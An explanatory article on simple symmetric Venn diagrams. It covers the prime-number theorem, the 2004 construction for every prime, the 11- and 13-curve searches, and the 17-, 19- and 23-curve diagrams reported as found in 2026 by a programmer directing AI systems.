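# The 17-, 19- and 23-curve symmetric Venn diagrams found with AI in 2026

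## What was built, and what "simple" and "symmetric" mean

A Venn diagram is a drawing of overlapping closed curves in which every possible combination of "inside this curve" and "outside that one" appears. John Venn introduced these diagrams in 1880 as an aid to logic. Diagrams with more than three curves cannot be drawn with circles alone. A diagram with n curves is "symmetric" if it looks the same after 1/n of a full turn, and "simple" if no more than two curves meet at any point. The familiar three-circle diagram is both, and mathematicians have long looked for larger ones that are too. At the start of September 2026, the largest known simple symmetric diagram had 13 curves and dated from 2014.

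The programmer Chris Dzoba, directing two AI systems, found simple symmetric diagrams with 17, 19 and 23 curves. Dzoba (2026), in *Simple symmetric Venn diagrams with 17, 19 and 23 curves*, lists 22 of them: four with 17 curves, dating from 17 September; twelve with 19 curves, from 20 to 23 September; and six with 23 curves, from 5 and 6 October. No rotation, mirror image or exchange of inside and outside turns one diagram into another of the same size.

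Some press coverage gives smaller numbers because later versions of the paper added diagrams. The September version had nine 19-curve diagrams and none with more curves. The second version, dated 6 October, added five 23-curve diagrams, and the third, dated 10 October, added a sixth and three more 19-curve diagrams. An October report on the Polish technology site Chip.pl mentions only 17 and 19 curves and describes 23 as Dzoba's next goal, which matches the September version.

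### Regions, labels and ranks

In the familiar diagram of three circles, any point not on a circle is either inside or outside each circle, which allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each combination occurs as exactly one connected region. An n-Venn diagram extends this to n closed curves, none of which crosses itself, with each of the 2^n combinations of inside and outside occurring as exactly one connected region.

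The words "exactly one" rule out two kinds of failure. A drawing may lack some combination, in which case mathematicians call it an Euler diagram (Cipra 2004, *Venn Meets Boole in Symmetric Proof*), or a combination may appear in two or more separate patches. As Cipra points out, a curve drawn at random and copied around a centre often misses some combinations. When all of them do appear, some are often split into separate patches.

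Each region has a label of n digits, one for each curve, with a 1 if the region is inside that curve and a 0 if it is outside. With the circles in the order A, B, C, the label 110 belongs to the region inside A and B but outside C. A region's rank is the number of ones in its label. The three-circle diagram has one region of rank 0 (the unbounded outside, 000), three of rank 1, three of rank 2 and one of rank 3 (the middle, 111). In general, the number of regions of rank k is the binomial coefficient C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k of the n curves.

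A diagram is simple if no point lies on more than two curves. In the familiar three-circle Venn diagram, the circles meet at six points, and only two circles pass through each. If all three circles passed through the same point, the diagram would not be simple.

A diagram of n curves is symmetric if rotating it by 1/n of a full turn about some point carries the set of curves to itself. The curves are copies of one another, and the rotation shifts every label cyclically by one place. In the three-circle diagram, a third of a turn carries 100 to 010, 010 to 001, and 001 back to 100. The regions 110, 011 and 101 cycle in the same way. Regions that the rotation carries to one another form an orbit of n regions. Only the outside region and the region inside all the curves stay in place, and they are called the poles of the diagram.

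A diagram is monotone if every region other than the poles borders at least one region of rank one lower and at least one of rank one higher. The three-circle diagram is monotone; its region 100, for instance, borders both 000 and 110. According to *On Minimum Venn Diagrams* (Brenner, Gregor and colleagues, 2025), Bultena, Grünbaum and Ruskey proved in 1999 that a diagram is monotone exactly when it can be redrawn with convex curves, that is, curves without dents. The earlier 11- and 13-curve diagrams are monotone, but none of Dzoba's 22 new diagrams is.

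### Counting the crossings

The number of curves fixes the number of crossings in a simple Venn diagram. This follows from Euler's formula, which holds for any connected drawing of points and arcs in the plane:

V − E + F = 2

Here V is the number of points where curves meet, E is the number of arcs between those points, and F is the number of regions, including the one outside all the curves.

The formula applies because a Venn diagram with two or more curves is always a connected drawing. If two curves did not meet, they would lie apart or one inside the other, and at least one of the four combinations of inside and outside for that pair would be missing. Brenner and colleagues observe that two curves that meet at a point of a simple diagram must also cross there rather than just touch.

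Four arcs therefore leave every crossing. Each arc has two ends, so the number of arcs is 4V/2 = 2V. The number of regions is 2^n by definition. Substituting both gives V − 2V + 2^n = 2, and hence

V = 2^n − 2.

A three-circle Venn diagram has 8 − 2 = 6 crossings, 12 arcs and 8 regions, which satisfies Euler's formula because 6 − 12 + 8 = 2.

The table below applies the formula to the sizes that have mattered for simple symmetric diagrams. The fourth column gives the number of crossings in one slice, which is the total divided by n because a symmetric diagram consists of n identical slices around its centre.

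| Curves | Regions | Crossings | Crossings per slice | First simple symmetric diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 | the three circles |
| 5 | 32 | 30 | 6 | 1975 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 18 | 1992 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 2,046 | 186 | 2012 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 8,190 | 630 | 2014 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 131,070 | 7,710 | September 2026 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 524,286 | 27,594 | September 2026 |
| 23 | 8,388,608 | 8,388,606 | 364,722 | October 2026 |

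The formula also shows why simple Venn diagrams with many curves cannot be made of circles or ellipses. Two circles cross at most twice, so four circles, which form six pairs, have at most 12 crossings. A simple 4-Venn diagram needs 14. Scientific American's *The Curious History of Venn Diagrams* (2025) gives an equivalent argument: a fourth circle has to create eight new regions but can add only six crossing points. Two ellipses can cross four times, so five ellipses can have up to 40 crossings, which is enough for the 30 that a simple 5-Venn diagram needs. Six ellipses can have at most 60, two fewer than required. Each curve in Dzoba's 23-curve diagrams passes through 729,444 crossings.

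### Why the number of curves must be prime

The sizes in the table are all prime because a symmetric Venn diagram must have a prime number of curves. David Henderson discovered this in 1960 as an undergraduate at Swarthmore College and published it in 1963. He used a short counting argument.

Rotation does not change a region's rank, the number of curves that contain it. If the regions of each rank k from 1 to n − 1 fall into groups of n, then n must divide C(n,k), the number of regions of that rank. This holds for three curves, where both counts are 3. For four curves the counts are 4, 6 and 4, and 4 does not divide 6, so a symmetric 4-Venn diagram should be impossible.

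Only primes pass the divisibility test. Written out, C(n,k) is n! divided by k!(n − k)!. If n is prime, it divides the top of this fraction, and it cannot divide the bottom, where every factor is smaller than n. So n survives as a factor of the quotient. Now suppose that n is composite, and let p be a prime that divides it. Then

C(n,p) = (n/p) × C(n − 1, p − 1).

For n to divide C(n, p), p would have to divide C(n − 1, p − 1). The numerator of C(n − 1, p − 1) is (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − p + 1). Since p divides n, it divides none of these factors, so the test fails at k = p. With n = 4 and p = 2, C(4, 2) = 2 × 3 = 6, the case above. With n = 9 and p = 3, C(9, 3) = 3 × 28 = 84, which is not a multiple of 9.

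Other papers repeated this proof for decades, but it has a gap, which Wagon and Webb identified and closed in *Venn Symmetry and Prime Numbers* (2008). Henderson assumed that the regions come in groups of n, which the labels alone do not guarantee. For four curves, there are six labels of rank 2. Under cyclic shifts, 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1001 form a group of four, but 1010 and 0101 form a group of only two, because two shifts bring 1010 back to itself. The total of 6 is then 4 + 2, so there is no contradiction. To complete the proof, one has to show that no region labelled 1010 in a symmetric diagram could coincide with its own half-turned copy.

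Wagon and Webb do this with a geometric lemma: if a rotation (other than a full turn) carries a simple closed curve to itself, then the centre of the rotation lies inside the curve. The idea is roughly as follows. Suppose that the centre lay outside. Then a path would lead from the centre out to infinity without meeting the curve. Since the rotation preserves the curve, the rotated copies of the path would miss it too. These copies divide the plane into slices, rather like spokes, and the curve, being in one piece, would have to stay within a single slice. But the rotation moves every slice to another one, so it could not carry the curve to itself. (The full proof also deals with a centre that lies on the curve, and with paths that wander across one another.)

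In the supposed 4-curve diagram, a half-turn leaves the label 1010 unchanged. Only one region has that label, so the half-turn maps the region to itself, and by the lemma the centre lies in it. By the same reasoning, the centre also lies in the region 0101. Two different regions cannot share a point, so the diagram cannot exist. The argument works for every composite n. If b is a divisor of n other than 1 and n, the label 1010 is replaced by one that repeats a block of one 1 followed by b − 1 zeros, such as 100100100 for nine curves. This proves the theorem without binomial coefficients. The lemma also implies that the centre of any symmetric diagram lies inside all the curves, which is why the region 11…1 is one of the poles.

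The proof depends on each combination being a single connected region. Without that requirement, four curves can show all 16 combinations with perfect fourfold symmetry. Wagon and Webb reproduce an example of Grünbaum's that does this with four rotated copies of an equilateral triangle. Some of its combinations consist of separate pieces, including one made of two kite shapes. A rotation can swap two such pieces without either containing the centre, so the proof doesn't apply.

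### Grünbaum's question

Henderson's theorem rules out composite numbers of curves but leaves open whether a symmetric diagram exists for every prime. Dzoba credits the geometer Branko Grünbaum with first asking this in 1975, while Cipra traces the question to Henderson's 1963 paper. According to Cipra, Henderson gave two symmetric diagrams of five polygons, one with irregular pentagons and one with quadrilaterals. He also claimed to have found a diagram of seven irregular hexagons but later could not reproduce it.

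Grünbaum's 1975 paper contained a symmetric diagram of five ellipses. This was a surprise because Venn and others had believed that ellipses could not produce the 32 regions. Khalegh Mamakani and Frank Ruskey's *A New Rose* (2012) treats it as the first published simple symmetric diagram with five curves. Ruskey and Weston's *Venn Diagram Survey* (2005) reports an exhaustive computer search that found 243 symmetric diagrams with five curves, of which only this one is simple. Most of the non-simple ones are variants that can be made from another diagram by pinching neighbouring crossings together. Without those variants, the survey's count falls to 31, still with only one simple diagram.

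In 1975 Grünbaum wrote of a symmetric Venn diagram with seven curves that "at present it seems likely that no such diagram exists". In 1992 he constructed one while trying to prove that none existed. Anthony Edwards independently found others that year, as did Carla Savage and Peter Winkler. Edwards generated candidates with a program, eliminated by hand those that were not Venn diagrams, and named the rest after the cities where he found them. This partly manual search found five of the six monotone diagrams that also have a symmetry exchanging inside and outside. An exhaustive search by Ruskey later found the sixth, now called "Victoria".

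The *Venn Diagram Survey* counts 56 simple symmetric diagrams with seven curves, of which 23 are monotone and 33 are non-monotone. The monotone list is complete, and Ruskey and Weston believe the non-monotone list is too but have not proved it. One of Grünbaum's examples was non-monotone. Although non-monotone diagrams outnumber monotone ones at seven curves, the later searches for 11 and 13 curves covered only monotone diagrams.

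In 2004, Jerrold Griggs, Charles Killian and Carla Savage proved that symmetric Venn diagrams exist for every prime number of curves. Their diagrams have points where many curves meet, so whether *simple* symmetric diagrams exist for every prime remained open. Kahle (2019), in *Branko Grünbaum in Many Dimensions*, still listed this among Grünbaum's unsolved problems.

### As many crossings as possible, or as few

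Simple diagrams have the most crossings possible, 2^n − 2 for n curves. If more than two curves pass through a point, more than four arcs leave it, and Euler's formula then gives fewer crossings in total. Brenner and colleagues study the opposite extreme, "minimum" diagrams, in which as many curves as possible run through every crossing.

The same formula gives their lower limit. At most n curves can pass through a point, so at most 2n arcs leave it, and E is at most nV. Since E = V + 2^n − 2, V is at least (2^n − 2)/(n − 1), rounded up to a whole number. For three curves the bound is 3, compared with 6 crossings in the three-circle diagram. For seven curves it is 21, compared with 126 in a simple diagram, and reaching it requires all seven curves to pass through every point. For 19 curves it is 29,127, compared with 524,286 in a simple diagram.

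Nobody has found a diagram with more than seven curves that attains the lower bound on crossings, though Bultena and Ruskey conjectured that one exists for every n from 8 upwards. Brenner and colleagues came close with an eight-curve diagram that has 40 crossings, where the bound is 37. When n is a power of two, from 16 upwards, they built diagrams with at most 1 + 33/(8n) times as many crossings as the bound. This factor is about 1.26 for 16 curves and approaches 1 as n grows. They aimed for few crossings, which is the opposite of Dzoba's aim, and neither kind of diagram is a step towards the other.

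### What kind of record this is

Venn himself gave a method for drawing a simple diagram with any number of curves, so there is no maximum number of curves or crossings. The method adds curves one at a time, and each new curve winds through every existing region exactly once, cutting it in two. With 24 curves, it gives a diagram with 16,777,214 crossings, about twice as many as Dzoba's 23-curve diagrams have. But the curves have different shapes, and the diagram has no rotational symmetry.

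Peter Winkler conjectured in 1984 that a curve can be added to any simple Venn diagram so that it stays simple. Brenner and a partly different group of co-authors recently showed that this fails for every number of curves from six up. Of the 3,430,404 simple diagrams with six curves, 72 cannot be extended to a simple diagram with seven. Venn's method avoids this problem by drawing each curve so that another can always be added.

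Symmetry alone would not make these diagrams a record either, because the 2004 construction gives a symmetric diagram for every prime number of curves. Before 2026, no diagram with more than 13 curves was known to be both simple and symmetric. Requiring both properties is much more restrictive. With five curves, there are 20 simple diagrams and 243 symmetric ones, but only one diagram is both. Venn's method of adding a curve to an existing diagram doesn't help find such diagrams, because the curves in a symmetric diagram must all be copies of one another and their number must be prime, and 2 and 3 are the only consecutive primes.

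The record for simple symmetric Venn diagrams rose from 13 curves to 23 within three weeks. With Dzoba's examples, the earlier finds and the two-circle diagram, there is now one for every prime number of curves up to 23. These examples don't provide a rule for producing the next one, so whether one exists for every prime is still an open question. The smallest unsettled case is 29 curves, and a simple symmetric diagram of that size would have 536,870,910 crossings.

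## The 2004 construction that gives a symmetric diagram for every prime

Every search that produced one of Dzoba's diagrams started from the same 2004 construction. In *Venn Diagrams and Symmetric Chain Decompositions in the Boolean Lattice* (2004), Griggs, Killian and Savage answered Grünbaum's question for every prime, and their proof gives a method for drawing the diagrams.

Until then, the largest known symmetric diagram had 11 curves. Peter Hamburger presented it in 1999 and published it in 2002. According to Cipra, Hamburger found it without a computer search, by designing a compact blueprint (he called it a "doodle") for one eleventh of the diagram and rotating it. Griggs and colleagues replaced the hand-made blueprint with a rule that works for every prime.

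The method builds the diagram's dual map first and then draws the curves. The dual map has one point for each region and a line between two points whenever their regions share a boundary arc. Regions that share an arc lie on opposite sides of one curve and on the same side of all the others, so their labels differ in exactly one digit. The task is to place all 2^n labels in the plane and join enough pairs that differ in one digit, without any lines crossing.

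### Sorting the labels into chains

The Boolean lattice is the collection of all subsets of n things, ordered by inclusion. In terms of labels, one label lies below another if changing some of its 0s to 1s produces the other. A chain is a sequence of labels in which each step changes a single 0 to a 1. It is symmetric if the ranks of its first and last labels add up to n, so it extends equally far above and below the middle. A symmetric chain decomposition is a set of symmetric chains that together contain each label exactly once.

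Curtis Greene and Daniel Kleitman gave a simple rule for such a decomposition in 1976. Each 0 counts as an opening parenthesis and each 1 as a closing one, and they are matched in the usual way, which may leave some digits unmatched. Changing the first unmatched 0 to a 1 gives the next label in the chain. Each chain starts at a label with no unmatched 1 and ends at a label with no unmatched 0.

In 00100, for example, the 1 in third place closes the 0 in second place, which leaves the zeros in places 1, 4 and 5 unmatched. Changing them from left to right gives the chain

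00100 → 10100 → 10110 → 10111.

For three curves, the rule sorts the eight labels into three chains: 000 → 100 → 110 → 111, 010 → 011, and 001 → 101.

The chains are symmetric because the matched pairs never change. If the first label has m matched pairs and u unmatched zeros, its rank is m, and the last label's rank is m + u. The two ranks add up to 2m + u, which is n. No label belongs to two chains, because every step can be undone in only one way, by changing the last unmatched 1 back to a 0.

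### Choosing one label from each rotation class

A symmetric diagram consists of n identical sectors, so the construction needs only one label from each rotation class. When n is prime, every label except 00…0 and 11…1 has n different rotations. The hard part is choosing labels that still form chains. Griggs tried several rules that failed, and Cipra credits Killian, then an undergraduate working with Savage, with finding one that works for every prime.

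Killian's rule uses a block code. A label that starts with 1 and ends with 0 splits into blocks, each a run of ones followed by a run of zeros, and its block code lists the lengths of these blocks. The label 10100 splits into 10 and 100, so its code is (2, 3). Its rotation 10010 splits into 100 and 10, so its code is (3, 2). The rule excludes the other three rotations because they start with 0 or end with 1. The representative is the rotation whose code comes first in dictionary order, here 10100.

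The choice is always unique when the number of curves, n, is prime. If two different rotations of a label had the same code, the code would be a shorter sequence repeated two or more times. The block lengths add up to n, so n would equal the number of repetitions times the sum of the shorter sequence. Each block has at least two digits, so both factors would be at least 2 and n could not be prime.

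For five curves, the 30 labels other than the poles form six classes:

| Rank | Labels in the class | Representative | Block code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10000, 01000, 00100, 00010, 00001 | 10000 | (5) |
| 2 | 11000, 01100, 00110, 00011, 10001 | 11000 | (5) |
| 2 | 10100, 01010, 00101, 10010, 01001 | 10100 | (2, 3) |
| 3 | 11100, 01110, 00111, 10011, 11001 | 11100 | (5) |
| 3 | 10110, 01011, 10101, 11010, 01101 | 10110 | (2, 3) |
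| 4 | 11110, 01111, 10111, 11011, 11101 | 11110 | (5) |

The parenthesis rule needs one change for these labels: it has to leave the 1 at the start and the 0 at the end alone. Chains now start at representatives whose only unmatched 1 is the first digit, and they stop when only one unmatched 0 is left. For five curves this gives two chains:

10000 → 11000 → 11100 → 11110

10100 → 10110

All the labels in a chain have the same block code. The first unmatched 0 always comes directly after a 1, so changing it makes a run of ones one digit longer and the following run of zeros one digit shorter, which leaves the length of the block the same. So if a label is the representative of its class, the next label in the chain is the representative of its own class. Ruskey (2015), in *Recent Results on Venn Diagrams*, calls this the key observation.

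Griggs and colleagues asked whether the rotation classes also form symmetric chains when n is not prime. Jordan and Griggs, in *The Necklace Poset as a Symmetric Chain Order*, later gave an algorithm that produces such chains for every n. But Henderson's theorem implies that these chains cannot lead to a symmetric Venn diagram when n is composite.

### Assembling the five-curve diagram

The next step joins the chains into a single network. Every chain except the longest has a parent chain, whose first label comes from changing the last 1 in the chain's own first label to a 0. For example, 10100 becomes 10000, so the long chain is the short chain's parent. Griggs and colleagues proved that a line can also join the last labels of a chain and its parent. In this example, those labels are 10110 and 11110, which differ only in the second digit.

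Every chain except the longest starts one rank above its parent's start and ends one rank below its parent's end. It therefore fits beside its parent, with one line joining the two at each end, and any number of chains can nest this way without lines crossing.

Finally, the outside region 00000 joins the bottom of the longest chain, and the central region 11111 joins the top. The five-curve sector then consists of two routes from the outside to the centre, which share their first and last lines:

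| Route | Labels passed, from outside to centre | Curves crossed, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 00000, 10000, 11000, 11100, 11110, 11111 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Right | 00000, 10000, 10100, 10110, 11110, 11111 | 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 |

Five copies of this sector, placed around the centre, make up the whole dual map, which has 32 labels and 40 lines. Each copy shifts the labels by one more place than the one before, so the five copies of 10100 become the five labels of its class.

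The construction places a point in every face of this map, including the faces between neighbouring sectors, and draws an arc across every line to connect the points on its two sides. Arcs that cross a line where the first digit changes form curve 1, arcs that cross a line where the second digit changes form curve 2, and so on.

The last step is to show that the arcs of each curve form one closed loop. Take curve 1. Changing zeros to ones leads from any label that starts with 1 up the map to 11111, and the first digit stays 1 throughout, so the regions inside the curve form one connected piece. Similarly, changing ones to zeros leads from any label that starts with 0 down to 00000, so the regions outside also form one connected piece. The two pieces together fill the plane, so the border between them is a single closed curve. The same upward and downward paths make the diagram monotone.

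The construction works the same way for larger primes, but with more classes and chains. Seven curves give 18 classes in five chains, and 17 curves give 7,710 classes in 1,430 chains. Griggs and colleagues also applied the technique to all 2^n labels, without choosing representatives, and obtained a monotone diagram for every n, prime or not, though these diagrams have no rotational symmetry.

### Why so many curves meet at one point

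If a face of the dual map has 2k sides, then k curves pass through the corresponding point of the diagram. In the dual map of a simple diagram, every face has four sides. The five-curve map has two kinds of face with more than four sides.

Within each sector, the left and right routes enclose a six-sided face, so curves 2, 3 and 4 meet at one point. Between each sector and the next, another face reaches from the outside region to the centre. Every curve has to cross this face's boundary twice, so the face has ten sides and all five curves meet at one point inside it. The diagram has five points where three curves meet and five where all five meet. This total of ten is a third of the number of crossings in a simple diagram.

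In general, the number of crossing points equals the number of labels at a middle rank, C(n, (n − 1)/2), because each chain accounts for one face in each sector and passes through that rank exactly once. Bette Bultena and Frank Ruskey had shown in 1998 that a monotone diagram cannot have fewer crossing points, so the GKS diagrams are as far from simple as monotone diagrams can be.

For 17 curves the formula gives 24,310 points, less than a fifth of the number in a simple diagram. By Euler's formula, an average of 1 + (2^n − 2)/V curves pass through each point, where V is the number of points. The average is 4 for five curves, 6.4 for 17 and 7.2 for 23. All n curves meet at n of the points.

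### Half-simple diagrams

A point where many curves meet can sometimes be split into several points where fewer curves meet. In the dual map, this means drawing a line across a face between two labels that differ in one digit. The number of regions stays the same.

The six-sided face in the five-curve sector has 10100 and 11100 among its corners. These differ only in the second digit, so a line between them can cut the face into two four-sided ones. In the diagram, this splits the three-curve point into two ordinary crossings, one between curves 2 and 3 and the other between curves 2 and 4. Curves 3 and 4 only touched at the original point, so they don't have to cross after the split. Splitting the point in every sector raises the total from 10 crossing points to 15.

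Killian, Ruskey and colleagues (2004), in *Half-Simple Symmetric Venn Diagrams*, showed that the same thing works in every GKS diagram, for the face between a chain and the first chain attached beside it. The parent chain changes the same digits as the attached chain, in the same order, but it also changes two others, first digit a and then digit b. The attached chain starts with digit b already 1 and keeps digit a at 0 throughout. Until the parent changes digit a, the two chains' labels differ only in digit b. After it has changed both, they differ only in digit a. One can therefore draw lines between the two chains, like the rungs of a ladder, that cut the whole face into four-sided faces.

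Killian and colleagues proved that the resulting diagrams have, for large n, at least about half as many crossings as a simple diagram. They called the diagrams "half-simple" for this reason. The actual shares are somewhat higher:

| Curves | Simple diagram | GKS diagram | GKS share | Half-simple diagram | Half-simple share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 33.3% | 15 | 50.0% |
| 7 | 126 | 35 | 27.8% | 70 | 55.6% |
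| 11 | 2,046 | 462 | 22.6% | 1,221 | 59.7% |
| 13 | 8,190 | 1,716 | 21.0% | 5,005 | 61.1% |
| 17 | 131,070 | 24,310 | 18.5% | 81,787 | 62.4% |
| 19 | 524,286 | 92,378 | 17.6% | 329,289 | 62.8% |
| 23 | 8,388,606 | 1,352,078 | 16.1% | 5,308,423 | 63.3% |

Hamburger's original 11-curve diagram had 462 crossing points, the same number as the GKS diagram, although the two are different. He and Attila Sali later made versions with as few as 231 crossing points and as many as 1,001, or 11% and 49% of the number in a simple diagram.

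At 11 curves, Killian and colleagues also added 16 lines per sector by hand, after changing how the curve numbers shift from one sector to the next. This brought the total to 1,397 crossings, or 68% of the 2,046 needed. (The paper prints 1,392 because of an arithmetic error.) No more lines could then be added, so the remaining multiple crossings stayed. A different 11-curve diagram had reached 1,837 crossings by June 2005, still 209 short.

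### Pulling every crossing apart

It is always possible to pull a multiple crossing apart completely if one accepts extra regions. Nudge the curves slightly so that they cross two at a time. Suppose that k curves met at the point and that q two-curve crossings replace it. The number of crossing points rises by q − 1. The point had 2k arc ends and the new crossings have 4q, so the number of arcs rises by 2q − k. Euler's formula then gives the number of new regions:

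(2q − k) − (q − 1) = q − k + 1.

The three-curve point above has k = 3 and q = 2, so it produces no new regions, but each five-curve point produces at least two. On one side of a five-curve point, the order of the curves from the outside inwards is 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, as in the right-hand route of the sector. On the other side is the left-hand route of the next sector, where the shifted numbering gives the order 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. Curve 5 has moved from last place to first, so it must cross the other four, and curve 2 must also cross curves 3 and 4. There are therefore at least six crossings, which give at least 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 new regions.

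Suppose curve 2 crosses curves 4 and 3 first, and curve 5 then crosses all the others. The two new regions are labeled 11100 and 11000. Regions in the sector's longer chain already have these labels, so each label now occurs twice. A different order of crossings would give different labels, but they would also be duplicates, because the GKS diagram already contains a region for every label.

Pulling apart all the points of the five-curve diagram in this way gives it 40 crossings and 42 regions, ten more than the 32 regions of a five-curve Venn diagram. It is symmetric and simple, but it is no longer a Venn diagram, because some combinations occur in two separate regions.

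For the larger sizes, OpenAI's Codex built the resolved diagrams that the searches started from. Dzoba gives the number of duplicate regions in each, meaning the regions beyond the first for each label. The last column follows from Euler's formula.

| Curves | Labels | Duplicate regions | Duplicates as a share of labels | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 131,072 | 69,394 | 53% | 200,464 |
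| 19 | 524,288 | 305,862 | 58% | 830,148 |
| 23 | 8,388,608 | 5,323,948 | 63% | 13,712,554 |

Each of these diagrams contains every label, so a search that starts from one has to remove the duplicates without permanently losing any label. The symmetry makes the duplicates come in orbits of n, so there are 4,082 orbits to remove at 17 curves, 16,098 at 19 and 231,476 at 23.

Some of the duplicate regions have many boundary arcs. Dzoba numbers the curves from 0, and in the resolved 17-curve diagram the label for "inside curves 0, 1 and 4 only" belongs to two regions, one with 4 arcs and the other with 17. At 19 curves, the label for curves 0, 3 and 4 also belongs to two regions, one of which has 18 arcs, and this duplicate later delayed the 19-curve search.

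## The 11- and 13-curve diagrams of 2012 and 2014

Khalegh Mamakani and Frank Ruskey, computer scientists at the University of Victoria in Canada, found the first simple symmetric diagram with 11 curves in March 2012 and later one with 13. They wrote monotone diagrams as sequences of numbers, instead of starting from the 2004 construction, and had a program look for sequences that describe a Venn diagram. To make the search short enough, they considered only diagrams with an extra, mirror-like symmetry.

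### Earlier attempts at 11 curves

One approach before 2012 was to take a symmetric diagram with points where more than two curves cross and split as many of those points as possible. Killian and colleagues made their half-simple diagrams this way. According to the *Venn Diagram Survey*, Hamburger, Petruska and Sali extended Hamburger's method to build the non-monotone diagram with 1,837 of the 2,046 crossings.

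In *A New Rose*, Mamakani and Ruskey wrote that simplifying the GKS diagram could never have produced a truly simple one. Pulling apart all its multiple crossings creates duplicate regions, as in the five-curve example.

Mamakani and Ruskey also knew of several failed attempts by others, including incorrect constructions and computer searches that found nothing. An exhaustive search does work for seven curves. In *Generating Simple Convex Venn Diagrams*, Mamakani, Myrvold and Ruskey checked all 686,125,440 candidates for one slice of a monotone seven-curve diagram and confirmed that they yield exactly 23 different diagrams. For 11 curves, there are about 10^145 such candidates, far too many to list.

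### Writing a diagram as a crossing sequence

Any simple monotone diagram can be redrawn so that every ray from the centre meets each curve exactly once and no ray passes through two crossings. Each ray gives an order of the curves, from the outside in. As the ray turns, this order changes only at crossings, where two neighbouring curves swap places. The crossing sequence lists the position of each swap in the order. An entry of 1 means the two outermost curves cross, 2 means the second and third cross, and so on up to n − 1 for n curves. For the three circles, the sequence is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2.

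The order of the curves also gives the labels of the regions along the ray. For example, between the second and third curves, the ray is inside the two outermost curves and outside all the others. A swap between places k and k + 1 changes only the region between those places, which has rank k. Each entry k therefore starts one new region of rank k, and a slice must contain exactly C(n,k)/n entries equal to k.

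Grünbaum's five ellipses show how a program rebuilds a diagram. One slice has the sequence 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2. The table labels the curves A to E so that the rotation carries each curve to the next and E back to A. The ray starts with the curves in the order D E B C A.

| Entry | Curves that cross | Order afterwards, from outside in | Curves containing the new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D and E | E D B C A | E |
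| 3 | B and C | E D C B A | C, D, E |
| 2 | C and D | E C D B A | C, E |
| 4 | A and B | E C D A B | A, C, D, E |
| 3 | A and D | E C A D B | A, C, E |
| 2 | A and C | E A C D B | A, E |

The final order is the starting order with every letter moved on by one. The next slice repeats the six entries with the new letters, and after five slices the order is D E B C A again. The six new regions belong to six different orbits, so their rotations give all 30 regions other than the poles. The program draws each curve by following its letter. Curve A stays innermost for the first three crossings and then moves one place outwards at each of the next three.

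A sequence fails if any label comes up twice. A program that adds one entry at a time detects a repeat immediately and can discard every sequence with the same beginning. It then goes back to its last choice and tries another, a method called backtracking. If two consecutive crossings involve separate pairs of curves, as the entries 1 and 3 do above, swapping them does not change the diagram, so the program needs to try only one order.

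Mamakani and colleagues used these rules to list all simple monotone diagrams with six curves, symmetric or not. They put the number of possible sequences at about 2.66 × 10^37, but a version of the program running on 64 processors finished in a few hours. Each of those sequences has 62 entries, compared with 186 for one slice of an 11-curve diagram.

### Crosscut symmetry

Mamakani and Ruskey shortened the search by requiring what they called crosscut symmetry. A crosscut is a stretch of one curve that crosses each of the other curves once, in succession. In the five-curve example, curve A crosses B, D and C in the last three steps and then E in the first step of the next slice, moving from the innermost place to the outermost. A symmetric diagram with more than three curves has either one crosscut for each curve or none.

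The regions on one side of A's crosscut are outside A, and those on the other side are inside it. In the table, the first three new regions lie inside E, CDE and CE, and the last three lie inside the same sets of curves with A added. A diagram has crosscut symmetry if its regions pair up in this way across the crosscut, so that the two sides are almost mirror images.

The formal definition requires that, within a suitably chosen slice, the list of crossings along each of the other curves read the same in both directions. In one of the seven-curve diagrams, for example, curve 5 crosses curves 4, 6, 3, 6 and 4, then the crosscut of curve 1, and then 4, 6, 3, 6 and 4 again.

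A region inside the crosscut's curve has rank one higher than its partner outside, so an entry k on one side corresponds to an entry k + 1 on the other. Mamakani and Ruskey proved that a simple, symmetric, monotone diagram has crosscut symmetry exactly when the sequence for one slice can be written in four parts:

ρ, α, δ, α′

- ρ is 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, …, n − 2, n − 3, which describes the zigzag edge of the slice.
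- α is the part that the search has to find.
- δ is n − 1, n − 2, …, 3, 2, which describes the crosscut apart from its last crossing.
- α′ is α in reverse order with 1 added to each entry.

For five curves α is empty, and ρ and δ alone give the sequence 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2. One of the seven-curve diagrams has the sequence

1, 3, 2, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 3, 4.

Reversing α gives 4, 3, 2, 3, and adding 1 to each entry gives the last part.

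The length of α is (2^(n−1) − (n − 1)²)/n, a little less than half the length of the slice. A formula in *A New Rose* for the number of crossings on one side of the crosscut also determines how often each number occurs in α. For seven curves, α must contain one 2, two 3s and one 4, which can be arranged in only 12 ways. The search finds two diagrams, one with α = 3, 2, 3, 4 and the other with α = 3, 2, 4, 3.

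The other 21 monotone seven-curve diagrams lack crosscut symmetry, so requiring it excludes most of the solutions. But this requirement excludes a far larger share of the candidates, as the last two columns of this table show. Those columns count all the ways to arrange the entries with the right number of each, starting each slice at its only 1.

| Curves | Entries in a slice | Entries in α | Arrangements of the whole slice | Arrangements of α |
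|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| 7 | 18 | 4 | 686,125,440 | 12 |
| 11 | 186 | 84 | about 10^145 | about 10^59 |
| 13 | 630 | 304 | about 10^535 | about 10^245 |
| 17 | 7,710 | 3,840 | about 10^7,148 | about 10^3,491 |

### From 11 curves to 13

Even 10^59 arrangements are too many to try one by one, but backtracking discards most of them early, and the search did not need to be exhaustive. The search found more than 200,000 simple symmetric diagrams with 11 curves. Mamakani and Ruskey named the first one Newroz, after the Kurdish and Persian celebration of the first days of spring. The name means "the new day" or "the new sun", and to English speakers it sounds like "new rose". Mark Weston in Victoria and Rick Mabry at Louisiana State University in Shreveport independently checked the diagram. *A New Rose* gives no computing time for the search.

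The first attempts at 13 curves failed. A 13-curve search with crosscut symmetry has about 10^245 possible arrangements, more than an 11-curve search without it.

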